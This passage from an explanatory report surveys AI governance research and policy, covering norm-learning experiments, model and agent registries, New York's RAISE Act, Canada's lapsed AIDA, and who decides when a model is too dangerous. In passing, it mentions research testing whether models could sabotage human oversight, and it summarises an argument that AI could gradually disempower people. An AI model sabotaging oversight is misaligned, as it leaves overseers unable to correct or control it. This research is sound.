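The experiment leaves out the hardest part of the problem, because the programmers chose the taboos, marked the offenders and awarded 15 points for each justified punishment. In real life, a bystander who confronts a rule-breaker often gets no reward, only trouble. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, also varied the number of players, the number of berry types and the delay before the poison took effect. The advantage of the silly rule tended to grow as the poison became harder to identify, though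 not steadily, and it was largest with eight players, the standard setting. The agents belong to an earlier period of AI and had no language, so the result is more useful for understanding how societies might learn norms than for aligning a current model.

### Can language models learn a new norm?

Hadfield's group at Johns Hopkins has since tested language models on invented norms that couldn't have been in their training data. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) had a small model debate difficult exam questions with two others. The other two shared a secret rule, such as replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". If the first model broke the rule, the other two answered only "No response."

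The newcomer could not learn the rule from a memory of the last ten debates alone, even when a much stronger model replaced it. Adding a separate component for working out norms helped a great deal, but the results varied with the type of rule. The newcomers also copied habits that nobody enforced, and those that followed the real rule best copied the most. They kept doing so even when the researchers penalised it.

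*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test with stronger models. A newcomer enters a simulated place such as a café or shop, where there is a hidden rule about, for example, which door to use or how to queue. Anyone who breaks the rule gets a red X. After 200 steps, the newcomer must complete new tasks without breaking the rule.

| Participant | Tasks completed without a violation |
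|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 90.7% |
| Humans, best result for each rule | 88.0% |

The gap between 44.0 and 90.7 per cent shows that GPT-5.6 Sol could mostly follow a rule but often failed to discover it. The models learned mainly from their own punishments, less from those of others, and almost nothing from observing correct behaviour. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol worked on the assumption that agents had to keep away from members of another group. It revised this only after being punished itself, although 173 observed moves had already contradicted it. Learning this way would be worrying in a care robot, because each mistake would harm someone.

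The human figure is inflated because it takes the best of about four attempts at each rule. Li and colleagues also did not test the newest models, so the gap may already be smaller. They found less indiscriminate copying than Wynn and colleagues did. When they gave the background characters a meaningless habit, GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook it for the rule. A stronger model and a clearer signal of punishment could both explain the difference.

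### Registering frontier models

A community can punish an AI system only if it can find out what the system is and who is responsible for it. Hadfield addresses this in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* by proposing one registration regime for frontier models and another for AI agents. Nobody could legally sell or use either until a public authority had a record of it. US states already require registration for cars, and federal agencies require it for pesticides and securities offerings.

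Hadfield first proposed a registry for frontier models in 2023, with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. Developers would tell the government how much computing power and data they had used in training, where the data came from, how many parameters the model had, what tests they had run, and what they knew about its abilities and risks. They would not have to pass any test. The disclosures would be confidential, because their purpose is to let the government see what companies are building and develop its own expertise. Incomplete or fraudulent disclosure would bring penalties.

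Commercial buyers would also have to check that a model is registered, or face a penalty, just as an employer must check that a new worker has permission to work. Foreign developers would therefore need to register if they wanted customers in the country.

The buyers' duty also allows the registry to serve as an off-switch. If one developer reported a dangerous ability that others had not yet looked for, the government could suspend the registration of the models concerned, and customers would have to stop using them. For this to happen quickly, software might need to check the registry every time a customer sends a request to a model.

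Suspending a model's registration could work well if the model runs on the developer's own servers, but it works much less well for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, because suspension does not delete the copies. Law-abiding companies would probably stop using the model and cloud providers might refuse to host it, but a criminal would ignore the registry. Users also often retrain open models, and somebody would have to decide whether an altered copy still counted as the registered one.

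Hadfield leaves open whether a business should have to check a model it has downloaded for internal use. She says open-weight models are much smaller than GPT-4 and so fall outside the definition of a frontier model. That remark is now out of date. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, more than outside estimates for GPT-4, and the best open-weight models are now only some months behind the leading closed ones. The registry would still give government useful information about open-weight models, but government couldn't use it to shut them down.

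### Registering AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts on a general instruction with little human supervision. Hadfield gives the example of an agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million by selling goods online. It might sign supply contracts, hire people and set prices. If it broke a contract, the supplier would need to know whom to sue, but might be unable to trace the user.

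Companies register a name and an address for legal papers, and Hadfield would require something similar for AI agents. If legislators made the user or the developer liable for whatever an agent does, the register would link each agent to that person or company.

Alternatively, they could let the agent itself own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, which is what legal personhood means. Hadfield thinks this might happen if tracing every transaction to a human became too expensive, or if holding users responsible for actions they couldn't foresee began to seem unreasonable. Corporate personhood developed for comparable reasons.

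A user could avoid liability by acting through an agent with no money. Hadfield notes that agents would need assets or insurance to meet claims against them. If the required amount were low, users could keep the profits and leave victims with most of the losses. Anyone dealing with an agent would also have to check its registration, so the government could cut off the agent's business by revoking that registration.

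### New York's register of developers

New York has adopted a narrower kind of registration. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The state has already opened registration for large frontier developers, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). These are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

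The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to IRMI, an insurance publisher. Llama 3.1 falls below that threshold but would probably have exceeded Hadfield's original one. The law firm Davis Polk explains that all frontier developers must publish reports on their models and tell the state's financial regulator about critical safety incidents. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a safety framework.

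New York thus registers companies, while Hadfield would register each model. Companies must publish much of what New York requires, which lets outside researchers check it but gives them a reason to disclose less. The act also puts its duties on developers and doesn't require customers to check anything. If a model proved dangerous, the state could fine its developer but would have no register from which to remove the model. The fine for a first violation is up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue.

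### Other views at the institute

The philosopher Karina Vold and the computer scientist Ashton Anderson are working on a problem much like that of the teacher's bonus. Companies can easily measure whether a user likes a chatbot's answer, but not whether the advice helps the user over several years. With Louis Tay of Purdue University, Vold and Anderson lead Florea AI, a three-year project with US$3.6 million from the Templeton Foundation, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI research leads ask whether AI can support human flourishing*. They want to design conversational systems that benefit people psychologically and find ways to measure the effects.

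At a project workshop in July 2026, researchers discussed a proposal for an optional mode that would aim for steady progress and fewer regrets, and would sometimes push back. Making it optional partly addresses the worry about paternalism, but somebody still has to define a good life well enough to train a model on it, and any such measure will also leave things out.

Roger Grosse studies how training produces a model's behaviour. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse and colleagues estimated which passages of training text had most affected a particular answer, in models with up to 52 billion parameters. In larger models, the influential passages tended to share ideas with the answer rather than just words. Methods like this could help researchers find where a model picked up an unwanted value, although the estimates are approximate. Grosse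 and David Duvenaud have also worked on tests of whether models could sabotage human oversight.

LaCroix treats alignment as a question of power, of who gets to set a system's objectives and who has to live with the results. This exposes a weakness in the comparison with contracts, since an employer and a worker both agree to their contract, but most people affected by an AI system have agreed to nothing. Implied terms protect them only as far as the community's norms do.

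Duvenaud worries that people could lose influence even if every AI system did what its owner wanted. Jan Kulveit, Duvenaud and colleagues set out the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI did most of the work, a government could raise its revenue from AI companies and would have less reason to listen to voters. People who lost economic power would then find it harder to defend their political power.

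One reply is that people with aligned AI could ask it to warn them and help them organise. That might work if they acted early, but each company and country would still face pressure to hand over more decisions to keep up with its rivals.

The argument also raises a difficulty for Hadfield's programme. In her theory, a norm exists because members of a group punish the same behaviour. If AI agents came to do most of the trading, hiring and punishing, their behaviour would largely determine the norms, and an agent that learned those norms perfectly would mostly be learning how other AI agents behave.

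## Advice to Canada, and David Lie on who should decide

Hadfield took both of her main proposals, the registry and regulatory markets, to the Canadian Parliament in 2023, while MPs were studying the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). The government had introduced AIDA in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which would also have replaced the federal privacy law for businesses. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended on 6 January 2025, the day Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation.

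### What AIDA would have required

The original draft put duties on companies with "high-impact" AI systems but left the government to define that term later, in regulations. Businesses and MPs asked for more clarity. François-Philippe Champagne, the minister responsible, sent amendments to the House of Commons industry committee on 28 November 2023. In them, his department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023), listed seven classes of high-impact use: employment decisions, decisions about who gets a service and at what cost, biometrics, the moderation and ranking of online content, health care and emergency services, court and tribunal decisions, and policing.

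A company launching a high-impact system would first have had to assess the harm it might do, take measures to reduce that harm, test whether the measures worked, and make human oversight possible. If the system then caused serious harm, its operator would have had to report to a new AI and Data Commissioner and shut the system down until it was fixed. Similar duties would have applied to general-purpose systems, such as the models behind ChatGPT, and a qualified third party would have had to assess whether the developer had met them.

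AIDA did not regulate the government's own use of AI. It also exempted research and development, because it applied only once a system was on the market or in use. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who runs the non-profit AI Governance and Safety Canada, objected to that exemption in testimony published by the House of Commons of Canada (2024). He pointed out that somebody could steal or misuse an advanced system as soon as it existed.

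### What Hadfield asked MPs to change

Hadfield wanted Parliament to pass AIDA quickly, but with changes. Hadfield (2023) made six recommendations in *Submission to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology*. She signed the brief as director of the institute, among other titles, but filed it in her own name. When she testified on 29 January 2024, she told MPs that she was appearing "in a personal capacity" (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #106 for Industry, Science and Technology*). Her advice on the bill was therefore her own opinion, not the institute's formal position.

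| Hadfield's recommendation, 6 November 2023 | The government's amendments, 28 November 2023 |
|---|---|
| Cover harms to whole systems, such as financial markets, and create a registry of large models | New duties for general-purpose systems, partly because of risks to society at large; no registry |
| Create safe harbours and regulatory markets | Neither, although general-purpose systems would need a third-party assessment |
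| Define high-impact systems by how much effect they have | Seven classes, defined by use |
| Agree with trading partners to accept each other's rules | Closer alignment with the European Union's AI Act |
| Keep the commissioner inside the ministry | The commissioner stays there, with stronger powers |
| Leave the details to regulations | More detail in the act, with much still left to regulations |

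The government clearly agreed with her only about the commissioner, and on that point it was keeping its own plan. Viviane Lapointe, a Liberal MP, put her testimony to another witness later that week, according to openparliament.ca, but that doesn't show that it changed the bill.

Hadfield's most important objection was that AIDA treated AI like a consumer product, with each company checking whether its own system might hurt somebody. But trading programs that behaved sensibly on their own at many different firms might still all sell at once and cause a crash, even though every firm had passed its own check. She told the committee that every regulator should study how AI affects its ability to do its job. This is good advice, though the registry she proposed would probably not have covered the trading programs in her example. She wanted it to cover models at or slightly above the level of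 GPT-4, and most trading programs are far smaller.

She also thought it was a mistake to define high-impact systems by field. A program that books hospital appointments and one that chooses treatments are both used in health care, but only the second is likely to do serious harm. Todd Bailey of Scale AI, which funds AI projects in Canadian industry, similarly objected that the class for services could cover almost everything. The government answered that duties would grow with the risk, so a harmless use within a class would need very little work.

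That answer deals with much of the cost, though a company would still have to show that its use was harmless. Hadfield's alternative is harder for companies to predict. A company can usually tell whether it is selling hiring software, but it may not know in advance whether a regulator will judge the effect to be "high". Businesses and MPs had asked most consistently for clarity.

To reduce uncertainty, she proposed the safe harbour, a temporary set of conditions that a company can meet to be protected from liability. She gave the example of an automated decision system that is equally accurate for different demographic groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lender's system assesses 100 applicants from each of two groups and gets 90 right in each. The ten mistakes in the first group are loans to people who can't repay, while those in the second are refusals of people who could have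 repaid. The system would qualify for protection because it is equally accurate for both groups, even though it wrongly refuses only members of the second. The government could tighten the conditions later, but applicants refused in the meantime might have no claim.

Bailey's main argument against Hadfield was about regulatory capture. She had suggested that the government certify independent companies to red-team models, since developers such as OpenAI were doing this themselves. He replied that certification would suit OpenAI very well, because smaller competitors would struggle with the cost. This argument has little force against the registry, which would have covered only the largest models and required no test, but more against a regulatory market for ordinary business software, where every small company would have to pay a regulatory service provider.

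Witnesses also disagreed about the commissioner. Hadfield feared that an independent commissioner with a mandate to prevent harm would give too little weight to the benefits of AI, and she thought an elected government should make such trade-offs. One critic, whose testimony appears on openparliament.ca, wanted a commissioner appointed by the cabinet who could audit companies proactively and impose penalties. Others saw a conflict of interest in a ministry that both promotes and polices the AI industry.

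The amendments went part of the way to meet them. The minister could have asked for an audit, but the commissioner would have had to refuse, with written reasons, if there were no reasonable grounds for one. The minister would have kept the power to order a company to stop. Hadfield became less firm under questioning and said an independent office under Parliament might also be useful as a centre of expertise.

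### Advice since the bill died

Arai (2025), a policy researcher at the institute, argued in a staff commentary, *What's Next After AIDA?*, a month after the bill died that AI governance in Canada had not stopped with it. She advised readers to look beyond federal legislation to the provinces, sector regulators, and the federal Treasury Board, which has had a directive on automated decisions by government departments since 2019.

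Her provincial example was Ontario's Bill 194. The province introduced it in May 2024 to set requirements for AI in the public sector and to strengthen privacy and cybersecurity, according to WeirFoulds' *Ontario's Bill 194 Proposes New Requirements Regarding Cybersecurity*. It became law that November. Since July 2025, Ontario's public bodies have had to report privacy breaches and assess privacy risks, according to a later update to Werner (2024), *Ontario Introduces Bill to Strengthen Cybersecurity and Trust in Public Sector AI*.

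Arai was right that governance continued, but Bill 194 and the Treasury Board directive do not replace AIDA. Both cover government's use of AI, which AIDA left out. AIDA was meant for private companies, and neither measure puts a general duty on a company that sells a chatbot or screens job applicants for a private employer.

The institute made a formal submission on privacy. In March 2025 the Government of Canada (2025) asked for advice on how to introduce the certifications of the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules Forum, an international body with nine member jurisdictions. Canadians' personal information often crosses borders, and people need some assurance that companies abroad will protect it. An independent organisation that the forum recognises checks a company's privacy practices and certifies them. Companies that process data on behalf of others have a separate certification.

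The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Data privacy and governance for Canadian innovation* recommended that Canada build the certifications into its wider framework for digital governance, to strengthen public trust and Canada's international standing. As in a regulatory market, approved private bodies do the checking. But participation is voluntary, so the scheme gives no assurance about companies that stay out. By September 2026, Parliament had a new privacy bill, C-36, and the software industry group BSA (2026) was commenting on what it would mean for data transfers.

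### Hadfield's economic case

In July 2025, a year after leaving Toronto, Hadfield again argued for Canadian regulatory markets in an opinion article for the Ottawa newspaper *The Hill Times*. Prime Minister Mark Carney had promised to use AI to raise productivity, and many people took this to mean that Canada should avoid regulating AI.

Hadfield argued that good regulation makes markets larger. Diners don't have to inspect a restaurant's kitchen because somebody else has done it. If they had to check for themselves, they would eat out less, and clean restaurants would lose business along with dirty ones. Similarly, a company may put off buying an AI system because it can't tell whether the system is safe or who will pay if it fails. A trusted check would remove some of that doubt. She warned that requiring too many impact assessments could raise the cost of AI without making it much safer.

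She also saw a new industry for Canada. Her example was Armilla AI, the Toronto company that evaluated TELUS's customer service tool and also sells insurance against AI failures. An insurer that has to pay for failures has a reason to measure the risk properly, and a customer can compare premiums. Canada could license such companies as regulatory service providers, use them at home first and then export their services.

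This is persuasive for ordinary commercial failures, which are common enough for insurers to price. It is much less persuasive for catastrophes, because insurers have few past losses to learn from and a catastrophe could cost more than any of them could pay. The export argument also depends on foreign governments accepting a Canadian licence.

Hadfield's scheme became milder between 2023 and 2025. In 2023 she told Parliament that government should require companies to buy regulatory services. In 2025 she suggested encouraging them to do so with safe harbours, and she mentioned neither a registry nor catastrophic risk. A government that wants growth is more likely to accept the milder scheme. But the companies most likely to fail a check would be the least likely to volunteer for one, and without a legal duty, the firms selling regulatory services would have fewer customers.

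### The national strategy

Canada's current national AI strategy is called "AI for All". According to *Insight on Canadian priorities* (2026), from SSHRC, the federal council that funds social science research, the strategy aims to make AI benefit all Canadians through responsible governance, widespread adoption, and investment in talent, infrastructure and innovation.

The strategy's emphasis on adoption fits Hadfield's 2025 article well, and its emphasis on governance fits almost anything the institute has recommended. Such broad agreement is no evidence that the institute influenced the strategy. But a strategy has no legal force. Canada would need legislation to compel a developer to register a model, hire a regulatory service provider or withdraw a dangerous system.

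In *Canada Cannot Compete on AI Regulation, but It Can Coordinate It*, Stevenson and da Mota argue that Canada should prioritize coordinating the rules it already has over passing new legislation. They note that AIDA spent nearly three years in Parliament without producing one enforceable rule. Coordination makes sense for uses such as hiring and medical devices, because human rights law and medical device regulations already apply to them. The government acknowledged, when it proposed its seven classes, that other laws covered them to some degree. Coordination would do less about frontier models, because Canada has few rules that apply to them.

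Two of the institute's researchers, Lie and Duvenaud, also advise the Canadian government directly on the risks of AI as members of its Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group.

### Who decides that a model is too dangerous?

Lie made his best-known argument about this in *The Mythos Question*, an article published in *The Globe and Mail* on 14 April 2026. Mythos was an Anthropic model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company had given it only to selected organisations. Lie and Schneier (2026) asked who should make such decisions. According to a summary by the Berkman Klein Center, a Harvard research centre with which Schneier is affiliated, they argued against letting private companies have unilateral control over AI that affects security and safety. The Schwartz Reisman Institute republished the article, but the opinions are Lie and Schneier's own.

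Hadfield had given Parliament one good reason for this view in 2023. Company executives have a legal duty to their shareholders, so even well-meaning ones should not decide alone how much risk the public will bear. Holding a model back also affects outsiders. When Anthropic chose which organisations could use Mythos, it in effect chose who would be protected first. Those organisations could find and repair their own weaknesses, while a hospital or power company without access had to wait.

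One company's caution also does little if its competitors are less careful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five companies each have an equally dangerous model and a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe to release. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one releases its model is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 per cent. A shared rule could reduce that risk, as long as whoever applied it made fewer mistakes than the least careful company.

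The most ambitious alternative would be a public body with the power to block a model's release. PJ Media's *Who Should Control AI's Most Disruptive Tools* (2026) quoted a proposal for a national AI laboratory that would examine every frontier model before release, much as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews new drugs. The conservative opinion site rejected the idea, arguing that it would hold back American companies while China had no restrictions. But China does regulate AI. Its standard for generative models sets numerical targets for refusing forbidden questions, and Tessari L'Allié told the Canadian committee that China was ahead of Western countries in regulating AI.

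A better reply to Lie and Schneier is that governments have interests of their own, and a government that wants a model for its armed forces isn't a neutral judge of whether that model is too dangerous. The developer knows its model best and can restrict it overnight, while officials may lack expertise or want the model for themselves. PJ Media also described a dispute in which Anthropic and the Pentagon each wanted to decide what was safe, and the US government declared the company a threat to the supply chain.

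Two months after the article, the US government did overrule Anthropic. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had asked only for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concluded that the result was a licensing system in practice.

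The withdrawal shows that a government can act quickly against a frontier developer, and 19 days without two models did not cripple the American AI industry. But export controls are meant to keep technology away from foreign rivals, and they are poorly suited to deciding whether a model is safe for the public. The decision also moved from a single company to a single department, and Lie and Schneier's objection to unilateral control applies to a government too, unless it works from published criteria, gives reasons and allows an appeal.

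AIDA would have done somewhat better. Under the amendments, the minister could have ordered a company to stop offering a general-purpose system if there were reasonable grounds to believe that the system posed a risk of imminent and serious harm, or if the company had broken the act and the violation could not be remedied. Those tests would at least have been public, though the minister applying them would also have been responsible for promoting the industry.

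Canada has few frontier developers, so most decisions about frontier models are made elsewhere. Anthropic's board and the US government, neither of which Canadians elect, can both decide which models are available in Canada. Canada's main source of power over foreign developers is access to its market. Hadfield's registry would have used that power by making it illegal to deploy or use an unregistered large model. But Canada accounts for only about 2 per cent of the world economy, and Bailey warned the committee that companies might cut the country off if its rules differed from those elsewhere. A foreign developer would probably accept an easy requirement such as registration, but might well leave rather than change its models for Canada alone.

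Hadfield's proposal for mutual recognition could help with this. Canada could accept a system that had passed a sufficiently strict foreign check, just as Ontario drivers can use their licences abroad. This would work only if the foreign check had known standards. Canada could judge whether the European Union's AI Act was strict enough, but would find it much harder to judge an informal American arrangement that officially requires no licence.

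Control over the Canadian market would also do little to stop an attacker in another country from using a model against a Canadian hospital. To protect the hospital, Canada would need early warning of what the model could do, and the people who defend Canadian networks would need access to it. Hadfield's registry would have required developers to report the known capabilities of large models intended for the Canadian market. It probably wouldn't have covered a model that its developer had decided not to offer in Canada.
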